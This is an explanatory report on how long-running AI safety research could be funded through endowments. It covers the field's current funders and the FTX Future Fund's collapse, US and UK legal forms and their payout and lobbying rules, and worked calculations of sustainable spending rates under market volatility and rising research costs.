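# Endowments for long-running AI safety work: spending rules, perpetuity and precedents

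## What an endowment is and how AI safety work is paid for now

An endowment is money that an organisation invests so that the returns, and sometimes part of the capital, pay for its work over many years. Universities, museums and charitable foundations have used endowments for centuries. AI safety is the research and policy work that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophes. The field is young, and its money has come mostly from grants by a fairly small number of donors, who decide every few years whether to renew them.

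Suppose a donor gives an institute $100 million, which it invests in shares and bonds. That invested capital is the *corpus*. The *payout rate* is the share of the fund's value that the institute spends in a year, so if it withdraws $4.5 million for salaries and rent, its payout rate is 4.5%. The *real return* is what the investments earn after inflation. If they gain 7% in a year when prices rise by 3%, the real return is a little under 4%, because the resulting $107 million buys what about $103.9 million would have bought a year earlier.

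The managers of a *perpetual fund* aim to keep its real value and never close it. With a steady 4% real return and a 4% payout rate, the institute could spend $4 million a year from its $100 million, in today's money, indefinitely. The managers of a *spend-down fund* plan to use up all its capital by a set date or event. If the institute spent the $100 million over ten years at the same real return, it could spend about $12.3 million a year, roughly three times as much.

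An *operating reserve* is cash to cover some months of costs. It is easy to confuse with an endowment because both are unspent money. An institute with yearly costs of $12 million and $6 million in the bank can cover its costs for half a year if a grant comes late, but the interest on $6 million would pay for one or two researchers at most.

### How much capital a budget needs

To find the corpus that a given budget requires, divide the budget by the payout rate. An institute that spends $10 million a year and pays out 4.5% needs

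$10 million ÷ 0.045 ≈ $222 million,

or about $22 of capital for every dollar of yearly spending. The result moves a good deal with the rate. At 3% the same institute needs $333 million, and at 6% it needs $167 million.

The same calculation for the whole field requires an estimate of what philanthropists spend on it. The most complete recent estimate comes from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a table of funders kept up to date by Manifund, an online platform for small grants. As of 1 November 2026, its entries add up to about $566 million for 2025 and about $1.85 billion expected for 2026. At a 4.5% payout, an endowment covering all of this spending would need about $12.6 billion at the 2025 level and about $41 billion at the 2026 level.

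These figures are rough, since many are best guesses and some money appears twice because one funder gives through another. The table omits a few grantmakers, including the Future of Life Institute, which lists about $7 million of grants for 2025, and excludes what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. Timing probably distorts the figures more. Funders tend to count a two- or three-year grant in full in the year they approve it, but an endowment only has to cover what organisations spend each year. So $41 billion is likely too high for the field at its present size, though the field is growing fast enough that this may soon change.

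### Who pays now

Six funders account for more than nine-tenths of the money in Manifund's table.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Source of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B | Mainly Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | A large stake in OpenAI |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | Major donors whom it advises |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | A Swiss nonprofit that seeks no donations |
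| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100M | More than a dozen donors who pool their money |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | Jaan Tallinn, joined in 2026 by Moskovitz |
| Seven smaller funders together | $32M | $138M | Various |

Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025, finds and recommends grants. Most of the money for them comes from Good Ventures, the foundation that Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, started in 2011. Around the beginning of 2025, Benjamin Todd estimated in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety* that Good Ventures provided more than half of philanthropic AI safety funding. He added that the organisations it supported often got about 80% of their funding from it, which he called "an extreme degree of centralisation".

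Coefficient's share was 72% in 2025, based on the totals in the table. Its own count of its AI safety commitments that year is lower, at $351 million, because it covers a narrower set of grants, but its share would still be about 69% using that figure. Its share is expected to fall to 54% in 2026.

Coefficient's share overstates that of Good Ventures, since Coefficient also directs other donors' money. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* attributes over $200 million of a total of just over $1 billion, across all causes, to other donors. If AI safety grants had the same mix, Good Ventures supplied about 58% of the field's philanthropic money in 2025, and its share in 2026 is probably a little under half. Much of the expected fall depends on the OpenAI Foundation, which by November had still not published a list of its grants for what it calls AI resilience. Without the foundation's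 $250 million, Coefficient's share for 2026 would be 62%.

A donor this large can reshape the field by changing what it funds. Todd listed several kinds of work that Good Ventures had recently stopped funding, including many Republican-leaning think tanks, research on whether digital minds could be sentient, and the "rationality community" around the web forum LessWrong. Todd guessed that groups in the excluded categories could reach only about a quarter of the available philanthropic money. These groups faced a bar 1.5 to 3 times higher than other applicants did in the grant round that Todd had just helped judge.

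Some of the excluded groups have since received money from the same fortune by another route. The Survival and Flourishing Fund calls itself a "virtual fund". It collects applications, and a changing panel of independent assessors recommends grants to donors, who keep their money until then. In its 2026 main round, Moskovitz committed $3.0 million to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, and $785,000 to the Foundation for American Innovation, one of the think tanks on Todd's list. Having different people judge some of his giving is of some help to the groups that Coefficient turns down, but the money still comes from him.

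Recent grants with a published term run from one to three years. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* page lists two small ones, $300,000 for twelve months in 2025 and $150,000 for another twelve in 2026, both for a series of meetings between leading scientists. Coefficient Giving's September 2026 post *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* describes two much larger ones: more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI. An endowment with a 4.5% payout would need nearly $780 million to give Redwood $35 million a year, and about $500 million to give Epoch about $23 million a year.

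Other organisations draw their budgets from several donors. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, raised over $30 million in commitments during 2025. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists five principal supporters, including Coefficient and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. FAR.AI said one benefit of having several funders was the ability to "weather funding environment changes".

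Most of those changes have lately been large increases. Coefficient committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and more than twice that in 2025, and was on track for over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had told applicants to expect $14–28 million from its 2026 main round but now expects to distribute about $64 million. The Long-Term Future Fund, for years a main source of small grants to individual researchers, gave $5–6 million a year until 2024 but only $1.2 million in 2025, and closed in August 2026. A successor has opened with about $0.9 million of the fund's remaining money.

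### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

In 2022 the field quickly lost a large donor, the FTX Future Fund. The philanthropic arm of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange founded by Sam Bankman-Fried, had launched the fund that February to support work on humanity's long-term prospects, including AI safety. The fund planned to give at least $100 million in its first year and possibly as much as $1 billion, according to Fortune (2022). Most of its money came from Bankman-Fried. According to a summary from the American Bankruptcy Institute, the fund had spent $132 million on 262 grants and investments by June, and it never disclosed its endowment. The fund reported that its awards had reached $160 million by 1 September.

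Only part of this was for AI safety. FTX is often said to have given or promised more than $530 million to over 70 AI organisations. *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI*, citing the New York Times, explains that $500 million of that went to one company, Anthropic. The Future Fund had earmarked $30 million for AI safety.

On 10 November 2022, a day before FTX filed for bankruptcy, the Future Fund's staff resigned together. In an open letter quoted by Fortune (2022), they warned of "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor". A person familiar with the matter put these at about $90 million, according to Financial Advisor's *Sam Bankman-Fried's Red Flags Were Seen in All Corners of His Empire*. The fund had announced $160 million of awards by September, so that figure would mean it had paid out $70 million or more, though the two figures come from different sources and may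 not cover exactly the same grants. Before the collapse, MITRE, a US research organisation, and the data website Our World in Data had both seen red flags, which neither would describe, and had not gone ahead with their grants.

Multi-year grants gave less protection than their terms suggested, because the donor still held the later instalments. The investigative newsroom ProPublica had a grant from another Bankman-Fried charity, with payments due in April 2023 and April 2024. In November 2022 the charity put both on hold, and ProPublica's leaders told staff they would use other resources to carry on.

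Recipients who had already been paid worried instead that they might have to return the money. Under US law, a bankrupt company's estate can try to recover money the company gave away before it failed (a "clawback") in order to repay creditors. A charity might therefore owe back a grant it had already spent on salaries. *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (Howcroft, 2023) reported that some researchers tried to return their grants before anyone could order them to.

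The estate's lawyers listed more than 1,200 charitable donations and began with the largest. By the time a court-appointed examiner reported in 2024, the estate had collected about $70 million from over 50 nonprofits without suing any of them, according to a passage quoted in the forum post *FTX Examiner Report*. That total covers gifts from the whole FTX group, not just the Future Fund. The lawyers had concluded that the smallest donations would cost more to pursue than they would yield, but the post's author knew of many recipients of less than $50,000 who had received clawback letters.

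The FTX estate's settlement with Effective Ventures recovered the full amount the group had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. Effective Ventures was the legal home of several charities in effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, and from which much of AI safety's early funding came. *EV updates* announced that the group's British and American arms together paid the estate $26,786,503. The same post set out a plan to turn the group's projects, including the careers charity 80,000 Hours, into separate legal entities, partly because the events around FTX had made the downsides of centralisation clearer.

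The losses hurt individuals most, because they had no reserves and no other donors. At least 20 researchers at leading universities had won Future Fund grants of more than $100,000 each. One Cambridge doctoral student had to drop out when the money fell through, according to PYMNTS's *FTX Collapse Robs Researchers of Funding*. Others, it is unclear how many, had left jobs to start projects because they were counting on the new money. Those who stayed in the field now had to compete for grants from the older donors, who had not planned to support so many people. Open Philanthropy invited applications from grantees who had lost funding and recommended $753,162 for individuals' career transitions, less than one per cent of the $90 million that the Future Fund had promised and would never pay. It helped some affected organisations through separate grants.

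Much larger fortunes are now becoming available. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that Anthropic went public in November 2026 and that its seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their shares, a commitment worth $112 billion at the offer price. Pollard cites an estimate that the leading US AI companies add at least $37 billion a year to intended giving for all causes, about twenty times what funders expect to spend on AI safety in 2026. Many Anthropic employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until the spring of 2027, so they and the charities hoping for their support have a few months to decide how much to spend immediately and how much to invest.

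## Legal forms an endowment can take and what each must pay out

An endowment needs a legal owner, which in the United States can be a charity, a private foundation or an ordinary company. The rules on spending and disclosure differ a good deal between them. The table compares six common arrangements.

| Form | Who controls the money | May they spend the capital? | Minimum yearly payout | What the public can see |
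|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donor-restricted endowment | The charity's board, within the donor's terms | Only as far as the donor's terms and state law allow | None | Totals on the charity's tax return |
| Board-designated endowment | The charity's board | Yes, by a vote | None | Totals on the charity's tax return |
| Private foundation | Its own board, often the donor and relatives | Usually | About 5% of investments | Grants, investments and large donors |
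| Supporting organisation | A separate board that the donor may not control | Usually | None for most; a formula for some | Its own tax return |
| Donor-advised fund | A sponsoring charity, which nearly always follows the donor's advice | Yes | None | The sponsor's totals, but not single accounts |
| Limited liability company (LLC) | Its owners | Yes | None | Very little |

### Endowments held by a charity

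A donor creates a donor-restricted endowment by stating in the gift agreement that the charity may not spend all the money straight away. The restriction also binds later boards, and the state's attorney general can enforce it. Changing the fund's purpose usually requires court approval.

Federal law sets no minimum payout for public charities. Brown, McGerty and Teodosio (2026) explain in *Understanding the 5% Payout Rule* that Congress exempted these charities, which have broad support, because they already run programmes and do not mainly hold investments.

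State law governs how much the board may take out. Nearly every state has enacted a version of a model law, the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Prudent Management of Institutional Funds Act* (2006), or UPMIFA. It replaced a 1972 model that let charities spend a prudent part of a fund's growth but protected the fund's "historic dollar value", the total of all gifts to it, each valued when the charity received it.

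That floor was too low after long inflation and too strict after a market fall. Suppose a donor gave $100 million and prices then rose by 3% a year for thirty years. The fund would need about $243 million to buy what the gift had once bought, but the floor would still be $100 million. If markets instead fell soon after the gift and left the fund at $90 million, the fund would be "underwater", and the board could not spend any of the capital. Lawyers disagreed about whether the board could still spend interest and dividends. Some boards therefore had a reason to buy assets that paid high income now but grew less later.

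UPMIFA has no such floor. A board may spend what it judges prudent after considering seven factors: how long the fund should last, the purposes of the fund and the charity, economic conditions, inflation, expected returns, the charity's other resources, and its investment policy. The board with $90 million left could withdraw 4%, or $3.6 million, if it had good reasons. But the drafters expected boards to try to preserve a permanent fund's purchasing power.

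States can add a presumption that spending more than 7% of a fund's value in one year is imprudent, with the value averaged over at least three years. A charity can rebut the presumption by showing that its decision was sound. Utah's code includes it under the title *Rebuttable presumption of imprudence*, and California's 2010 code, as reproduced on the legal website Justia, includes it too. The committee that drafted Kansas's version left it out. Supporters thought the presumption would curb the temptation to spend too fast. Opponents worried that boards would treat anything under 7% as safe, a reading the model law expressly rules out, and that no single number would suit periods of both high and low inflation.

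Donors who want a fund to close should say so in the gift agreement. Under UPMIFA, a gift "as an endowment", or an instruction to spend only the income, creates a permanent fund unless the agreement says otherwise. The agreement can set a fixed term, and the comments by the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws give the example of a fund to be spent over 20 years, for which a higher rate would be "both necessary and prudent". A donor who wanted an AI safety institute to use up $100 million in ten years, at about $12.3 million a year, should put that schedule in the agreement. The 7% presumption does not apply to spending that the agreement permits.

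UPMIFA's definition of an endowment fund excludes money that a charity has set aside on its own initiative. Lawyers call this a board-designated endowment, and *The Law of Endowments* (Dryburgh, 2017) calls it a "quasi-endowment". An institute might receive $20 million with no conditions and resolve to spend only 4% of it a year. If a large funder then left, the board could vote to release the rest the same week, but a later board could also release it for a much worse reason.

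According to *Endowment funds* (2026), a guide by the law firm Bates Wells, trustees of a *permanent endowment* in England and Wales may spend only the income, while trustees of an *expendable endowment* may turn capital into income by passing a resolution. Donors can also create a hybrid, whose capital the trustees may spend only in certain circumstances.

Trustees can sometimes spend or borrow the capital of a permanent endowment. According to the Charity Commission's *Permanent endowment*, they may spend the capital of a fund worth £25,000 or less if they are satisfied that this would serve the fund's purposes better. For a larger fund, they also need the regulator's permission. They may generally borrow up to 25% of a fund's value without permission if they repay it within 20 years. Trustees with a £10 million permanent endowment could therefore borrow £2.5 million to cover a gap between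 grants, but would need permission to spend even £20,000 of capital outright.

### Private foundations and the 5% rule

Congress introduced a minimum payout for private foundations in the Tax Reform Act of 1969. Donors were getting immediate tax deductions for their gifts but, as Roady (2006) explained, Congress was concerned that some foundations were accumulating income without making grants.

The first payout rule was stricter than today's. According to the Philanthropy Roundtable's *Private Foundations and the 5 Percent Payout Rule*, a foundation had to pay out its whole net income or 6% of its assets, whichever was higher. Congress had assumed that foundations could earn 8% while prices rose by 2%, which would let them pay out 6% forever, but real market returns in the 1970s were negative. By 1974 almost 5,000 foundations, about 15% of those that had existed in 1969, had given up their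 foundation status. The Roundtable, which campaigns against higher payouts, blames the 6% rule, but the 1969 Act also brought in other restrictions, so the rule was probably not the only cause.

Congress lowered the 6% to 5% in 1976 but kept the income test. When inflation was high, that test could erode a foundation's assets more than the percentage requirement. A foundation whose $100 million of bonds paid 12% while prices rose by 10% had to give away $12 million, and its remaining $100 million lost about 9% of its purchasing power. Congress dropped the test in 1981, and the Treasury regulation *Computation of undistributed income* applies the "greater of" formula only to years before 1982.

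The modern calculation is in the U.S. Code's *Internal Revenue Code § 4942* (2015). It starts with the average market value of the foundation's investments, minus any debt it took on to buy them. Buildings and other property that the foundation uses for its charitable work do not count, nor does a cash allowance of 1.5%. The foundation owes 5% of the result, less its tax on investment income. For a foundation with $100 million of investments and $6 million of taxable investment income, the sum is

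($100 million − $1.5 million) × 5% − $83,400 ≈ $4.84 million.

The foundation has until the end of the following tax year to pay this out. If it misses the deadline, it owes a tax of 30% of the shortfall, and a further 100% of whatever it still has not distributed after the IRS intervenes. A foundation that pays out more than it must can count the excess toward its requirements for the next five years, which lets a donor give heavily at a critical time and less later. If this foundation spent $20 million in a single year, it could give nothing for almost four years afterwards.

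Foundations meet the requirement mainly through grants to public charities, but the Treasury regulations also count reasonable administrative expenses and programme-related investments, such as a low-interest loan to a charity. A foundation can also count money it sets aside for a specific project, if it satisfies the IRS that it will pay within five years and meets some further conditions. Grants to a charity the foundation controls, or to most other private foundations, count only if the recipient passes the money on by the end of its next tax year.

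*Foundation Annual Investment Pool Returns*, from the investment consultancy Cambridge Associates, reports that grants made up 79% of what the foundations it covers spent from their portfolios in 2024, and administration about 15%. The law professor Ray Madoff has criticised the lack of a cap on administrative costs, because in a small family foundation much of that money may go to the donor's relatives and friends.

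Many boards treat the minimum as a target. The IRS's *Domestic Private Foundations, Tax Year 2022* (2026) gives a median payout of 5.71%. The Philanthropy Roundtable divided all foundations' giving by all their assets and found a higher average, around 7.5% for 2010–2022. Part of the gap probably comes from foundations that hold little capital and pass on new gifts almost as soon as they receive them. The median is likely the better guide for an endowed foundation. Candid, which collects data on nonprofits, also found that most independent foundations stayed around 5%. Boards can choose to pay out more. *Transparency for Accountability* (Palfrey, 2026) reports that the MacArthur Foundation spent more than 7% in 2025 in response to federal funding cuts.

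Private foundations also pay a yearly excise tax of 1.39% on their net investment income, which includes interest, dividends and realised gains. Before 2020 the rate was 2%, or 1% for foundations that met certain standards. At a real return of 4%, the tax typically takes less than 0.1% of the fund's value each year.

An AI safety institute could become a private foundation without planning to. To remain public charities, most research nonprofits must normally get a third of their support from the general public, government or other public charities. Interest and dividends do not count as public support, and only a small part of a single donor's gift does. An institute funded by one donor's endowment would probably fail this test. Universities are public charities by type and do not have to pass it, which makes them convenient hosts for an endowed research centre.

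A private foundation that does its own research can qualify as an *operating foundation*. It is then exempt from the ordinary 5% rule but must spend at least 85% of its net income, or of the 5% amount if that is lower, directly on its own work. The requirement is therefore at most about 4.25% of its investments, so an institute that spends 4.5% of its investments this way would meet it. Medical research organisations have their own payout rule.

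### Supporting organisations, donor-advised funds and companies

A supporting organisation is a separate legal body that exists to help one or more public charities. An institute could keep its endowment in one to make the money harder for creditors to reach if the institute were sued or went bankrupt. The charity usually appoints the organisation's board or shares board members with it. Under either arrangement, the law treats the organisation as a public charity too and doesn't require a minimum payout.

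Congress was more suspicious of Type III, a looser arrangement in which the charity has less say. Unless a Type III organisation is closely involved in the charity's work, it must pay out 85% of its net income or 3.5% of its assets, whichever is greater. The law firm Steptoe described this formula in the temporary rules, and the accounting firm EY reported that the IRS rejected suggested changes when it made the rules final in 2015. A private foundation cannot count grants to these organisations towards its own 5% payout requirement, so they suit gifts from individuals better.

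With a donor-advised fund, the donor gives money to a sponsoring charity, takes the full tax deduction that year, and recommends grants whenever they like. The sponsor legally owns the money and can refuse a recommendation, but rarely does. Federal law sets no deadline or minimum for grants from an account, although some sponsors have rules against leaving one idle.

A private foundation can meet its 5% payout by giving to a donor-advised fund, which has no minimum payout, so the money may stay invested for years. The Accelerating Charitable Efforts Act, introduced in the Senate in 2021, would have stopped foundations from counting these gifts toward the 5%, but Congress did not pass it. The lack of a minimum is useful to a donor who is unsure when AI safety work will most need money, but an institute cannot plan around money that no one has promised it.

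An LLC gives its owners the most freedom. Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026), in *AI companies are sketching plans to share their wealth*, report that Mark Zuckerberg and other technology donors have chosen this form over a foundation, and that Anthropic is using it for its Public Benefit Fund. An LLC can invest in companies or make payments to individuals. It is exempt from the 5% rule and has to disclose much less than a foundation. Its owners get a tax deduction only when their shares reach a public charity, not when they put them into the LLC. The owners can also stop using the money as an endowment whenever they want.

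### Changes to the law in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the House passed a tax bill that would have raised the 1.39% excise tax on private foundations' investment income in steps, up to 10% for foundations with at least $5 billion in assets. For a foundation in the top bracket with taxable income equal to 6% of its assets, the yearly tax would have risen from 0.08% of assets to 0.6%. The Council on Foundations' *One, Big, Beautiful Bill* confirms that the final law, which President Trump signed on 4 July 2025, left the increase out. The U.S. Code's *Excise tax based on investment income* still sets the rate at 1.39%, and its *Taxes on failure to distribute income* still required a 5% payout in February 2026.

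Rich private universities with at least 3,000 students now pay a tax of 1.4%, 4% or 8% on their investment income, depending on their assets per student. The 8% rate applies above $2 million per student. An AI safety centre whose endowment sits inside such a university may bear part of that cost, which somewhat weakens the case for using a university as host.

The law also made giving slightly less attractive to the richest donors. Those in the top bracket now save at most 35 cents of tax per dollar they deduct, down from 37, and people who itemise their deductions get no deduction for gifts up to 0.5% of their income. Companies can deduct gifts only above 1% of their taxable income. Fortune (2026) pointed out that the payout requirement was the only policy tool for influencing charitable money that these changes did not alter.

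More changes are possible. *Foundation assets keep growing amid tax threats* (Cohn, 2026) reported in June that foundation assets had reached nearly $2 trillion and that the administration was considering new taxes. A month later, a House committee took up legislation to make tax-exempt groups disclose foreign funding (Cohn, 2026, *House Republicans target tax-exempt groups with latest bills*). That could affect AI safety groups funded from abroad, for instance by the Swiss funder Macroscopic.

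Critics on the left want foundations to spend faster. *Gilded Giving 2026* (Collins, DeVaan and colleagues, 2026) argues that taxpayers subsidise up to 73 cents of every dollar that an ultra-wealthy American gives, so the public has a claim to see the money used. The 2022 edition of the report proposed a 10% minimum payout. Few portfolios could earn that for long after inflation, so a 10% rule would turn most foundations into spend-down funds.

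### Lobbying with endowed money

Much AI safety work aims to change laws, and an endowment's legal form limits how much of this work it can fund. Public charities and private foundations both fall under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, which bars them from supporting or opposing candidates for office. Public charities may lobby within limits. Lobbying means trying to influence legislation, directly or by urging the public to contact lawmakers. Advising a government agency on its rules and publishing a balanced analysis of a bill do not count as lobbying.

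A public charity can choose a numerical limit on its lobbying under section 501(h). The limit is 20% of its first $500,000 of yearly charitable spending, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, up to a ceiling of $1 million, which a charity reaches at a budget of $17 million. An institute with a $10 million budget could spend $650,000 on lobbying, with at most a quarter of that going to appeals to the public. Because the limit is based on spending, a large endowment raises it only when the charity spends from the endowment. Charities that don't choose this limit must keep lobbying to an insubstantial part of their work, which is a much vaguer standard.

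Section 4945 effectively bans private foundations from lobbying. It taxes their lobbying expenses at 20%, and at 100% if they do not correct the matter, with narrow exceptions such as defending their own legal powers. The same rule applies to operating foundations, so an institute that became a foundation because it relied on one donor's endowment would also lose its right to lobby.

A foundation can still support charities that lobby, as long as it does not earmark the money for lobbying. It can give general support or fund the other parts of a project. If a charity plans a $1 million project that includes $200,000 of lobbying, the foundation may contribute up to $800,000. The charity must get the remaining $200,000 from donors who are free to pay for lobbying, and this is often the hardest money to raise.

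"Social welfare" organisations under section 501(c)(4) may lobby without limit and take some part in election campaigns. Donors rarely endow them, mainly because gifts to them are not deductible. For a donor in the top bracket with enough income to use the whole deduction, giving $10 million to a charity costs about $6.5 million after tax, while giving it to a 501(c)(4) costs the full $10 million. Few donors will accept the extra cost for money that may sit invested for decades. The difference is smaller for a donor whose shares have risen a great deal, because a 501(c)(4) can usually sell donated shares without paying tax on the gain.

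Holding investments also creates a tax problem for these groups. A 501(c)(4) that spends money on election campaigns owes corporate income tax on that spending or on its net investment income, whichever is less. Without an endowment, it has little investment income to tax. Many advocacy organisations therefore pair a charity, which holds the long-term money and pays for research, with a sister 501(c)(4), which raises new money for lobbying each year.

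## How much a fund can spend without shrinking

The earlier example of a perpetual fund that earns and pays out 4% a year assumed a steady return. Real returns swing widely from year to year, which reduces the amount such a fund can spend even when the average return stays the same. Research costs that rise faster than other prices reduce that amount further.

### Tobin's definition

Economists usually start from James Tobin's 1974 paper *What Is Permanent Endowment Income?*, which defines an endowment's permanent income as the rate of spending it can sustain indefinitely. Tobin, an economist at Yale, called trustees "the guardians of the future against the claims of the present". He assumed that the institution would never close and that its trustees owed later generations the same support as the current one. For an AI safety institute, this would mean that its staff in 2056 could afford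 as much research as its staff in 2026. Both assumptions are open to dispute, but they allow trustees to calculate how much they can spend.

Income in Tobin's sense differs from the interest and dividends a fund receives. The foundation in the earlier example, whose bonds paid 12% during 10% inflation, had a permanent income of a little under 2%. A portfolio of shares that pay no dividends can have a permanent income of 4% or 5%, which the institute collects by selling a few shares each year.

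Large funds still describe their aims in similar terms. *Portfolio Choice with Sustainable Spending* (Campbell and Sigalov, 2020) quotes Harvard's commitment to maintain the long-term value of its endowment after inflation. It also quotes the managers of Norway's oil fund, who say the government may not spend more than the fund's expected real return. They put this return at about 3% a year, compared with 4% until 2017.

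### Why spending the average return is too much

A fund that follows Norway's rule and spends only what it expects to earn can still shrink. Suppose an institute has $100 million in investments that are equally likely to gain 21% or lose 9% each year, after inflation. The average return is 6%, and the *volatility*, the standard deviation of yearly returns, is 15%. At the end of each year the institute spends 6% of the fund's value at the start of that year, so the fund grows or shrinks by 15%. After two years there are three possible results.

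| Markets | Chance | Value of the fund |
|---|---|---|
| Two good years | 25% | $132.25M |
| One good year and one bad | 50% | $97.75M |
| Two bad years | 25% | $72.25M |

The probability-weighted average of these results is exactly $100 million, but the fund has a 75% chance of ending below that. A 15% loss after a 15% gain takes away more than the gain added, because it applies to a larger sum. Over longer periods the results spread out further. *Sustainable Spending and Portfolio Choice* (Campbell, 2022) explains that a few extremely rich futures balance many poor ones.

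Logarithms make it possible to calculate how much less the institute should spend. Let *m* be the average real return, *v* the volatility and *s* the payout rate. If the fund changes by a fraction *x* in a year, its logarithm changes by

ln(1 + x) ≈ x − x²/2.

The average of *x* is *m* − *s*, the return minus the payout. The average of *x*² is close to *v*², as long as the return and the payout are not far apart. On average, then, the logarithm of the fund changes each year by

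m − s − v²/2.

These yearly changes add up. After many years their total follows something close to a bell curve, and the middle of a bell curve is also its average. The median fund, which half of all possible futures exceed, therefore grows or shrinks at this rate. It keeps its value if *s* is no higher than *m* − *v*²/2. With an average return of 6% and a volatility of 15%, the limit is

6% − (0.15)²/2 = 6% − 1.125% ≈ 4.9%.

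An institute with $100 million could spend $4.9 million in the first year. If it instead spent 6% of its fund every year, the fund's median value would be about $71 million after 30 years and $32 million after a century. The average over all possible futures would still be $100 million.

A fund that spends its full expected return will almost certainly dwindle to nothing in the end, according to a proof by the economists Dybvig and Qin cited in *Dynamic spending and portfolio decisions with a soft social norm* (Mork, Harang and colleagues, 2022). *Optimal Spending Strategies for Sovereign Wealth Funds* (Aase, 2024) finds the same in a model where the payout leaves the fund at the start of each year. In this model even the average fund value falls, because money already spent earns no return. With a 6% return and a 6% payout, the average falls by a fifth in about 61 years. Aase's spending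 limit is about 4.8% for a return of 6% and a volatility of 14%, figures based on historical American data.

Aase accuses Norway of "doublethink" for wanting its fund to last forever while allowing itself to spend the whole expected return. Norway has sometimes spent less than its rule allows. Mork and colleagues put its 2022 spending at $30 billion from a fund worth about $1.3 trillion, which implies a payout of 2.3%.

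The deduction for volatility grows with the square of volatility. It is half a percentage point at a volatility of 10%, two points at 20% and four and a half points at 30%. Dybvig's *Using Asset Allocation to Protect Spending* gives the example of a fund with a 10% return, 3% inflation and a volatility of 30%. Its average real return is about 7%, but a payout of 4.5% would drive it towards zero, because the most it can spend without shrinking is about 2.5%. Dybvig compares preserving capital "on average" to making a fair bet on a horse race, which also preserves the bettor's money on average.

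Boards need to know which kind of average their advisers quote. Investment reports often give a compound return, the steady yearly rate that would have produced the same final value. In the example, a gain of 21% followed by a loss of 9% compounds to 4.9% a year. The compound figure already includes the effect of volatility, so a board that subtracts *v*²/2 from it counts that effect twice. NACUBO-Commonfund, a yearly study of American university endowments, describes the usual return target as inflation plus 5%. A 5% payout is sustainable if the target is a compound return, but too high if it is a simple average of yearly returns.

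Universities can also spend more than the formula allows because they keep receiving gifts. According to Cambridge Associates' *Fiscal Year 2025 College and University Investment Pool Returns*, universities withdrew an average of 5.1% of their investment pools that year, while gifts and other additions brought in 2.9%. An AI safety institute endowed with a single gift should work out what would replace those additions before it copies a university's 5% spending rate.

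### When research costs rise faster than prices

So far, "keeping its value" has meant keeping up with consumer prices. An institute buys researchers' time and computing power, and these may become more expensive faster than groceries and rent do. Tobin's test is whether the fund can support the same work, so the extra cost growth has to come off the payout rate as well:

s = m − v²/2 − g,

where *g* is the number of points by which research costs outpace inflation each year. If *g* is two points, the limit falls from 4.9% to about 2.9%. An institute that wants to spend $10 million in its first year would need $348 million instead of $205 million.

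If the institute ignored the difference and paid out 4.9%, its accounts would look healthy for a long time. The median fund would keep pace with consumer prices, but after 30 years its payout would buy only 55% as much research.

The best-known measure of such costs is the Higher Education Price Index (HEPI), which tracks what American colleges pay for staff, services and supplies. Higher Ed Dive reports that it rose by 3.6% in fiscal 2025, 3.4% the year before and 5.2% at its peak in fiscal 2022, compared with an average of 2.2% in the decade before the pandemic-era rise. Consumer prices rose by 2.6% in 2024–25, one point less than HEPI. In fiscal 2023 consumer prices rose faster, by 6.3% against 4% for HEPI, but Higher Ed Dive found that this had happened in only 21% of years from fiscal 2000 to fiscal 2023.

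Cambridge Associates (2026) also found that the median university's expenses grew faster than consumer prices between fiscal 2020 and 2025. Total expenses are a weaker guide to inflation than a price index, because they also rise when a university hires more people or adds programmes.

Professors' pay, probably the closest match in these data to researchers' pay, has not shown a lasting two-point gap. NEA (2026), a report from the largest American teachers' union, finds that average faculty pay rose by 1% in real terms in 2024–25 but was still below its 2008–09 level. Real pay fell again the following year, when the American Association of University Professors (AAUP) recorded a 2.3% rise in salaries from autumn 2024 to autumn 2025, against inflation of 2.7%. A university's experience would therefore support a *g* of perhaps one point, which gives a payout limit of 3.9%, and some of its research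 staff now cost less in real terms.

An AI safety institute's costs differ from those tracked by the Higher Education Price Index (HEPI). NCES's *Digest of Education Statistics* (2024) notes that HEPI leaves out spending on research. The index also gives weight to clerical and service staff, whom a small research institute hardly employs. The US National Institutes of Health has a separate index for biomedical research, but AI safety has no equivalent. The NIH index indicates how much the agency's budget must change to maintain its purchasing power, according to NIH's *Gross Domestic Product (GDP) Price Index* (2025).

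The main reason to expect costs to grow faster is competition for staff. Many people who can do technical safety research could also work for an AI company, so an institute has to raise its pay when the companies do or lose some of them. Few historians or biologists have a similar alternative.

Computing costs could rise or fall. The price of a given calculation falls over time, but useful experiments often need more calculations as the models under study grow. If the price fell by 30% in a year and the number of calculations needed doubled, the bill would rise by 40%. The bill could fall for an institute that studies small models or mostly does policy work. Cheaper AI labour might also replace some of the staff time an institute now pays for.

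The mix of costs also changes over time. If salaries make up 70% of the budget and rise three percentage points a year faster than inflation, while computing makes up the other 30% and rises with inflation, total costs would outpace inflation by 2.1 points in the first year. After 30 years, salaries would make up 85% of the cost of the same work, and total costs would outpace inflation by almost 2.6 points a year.

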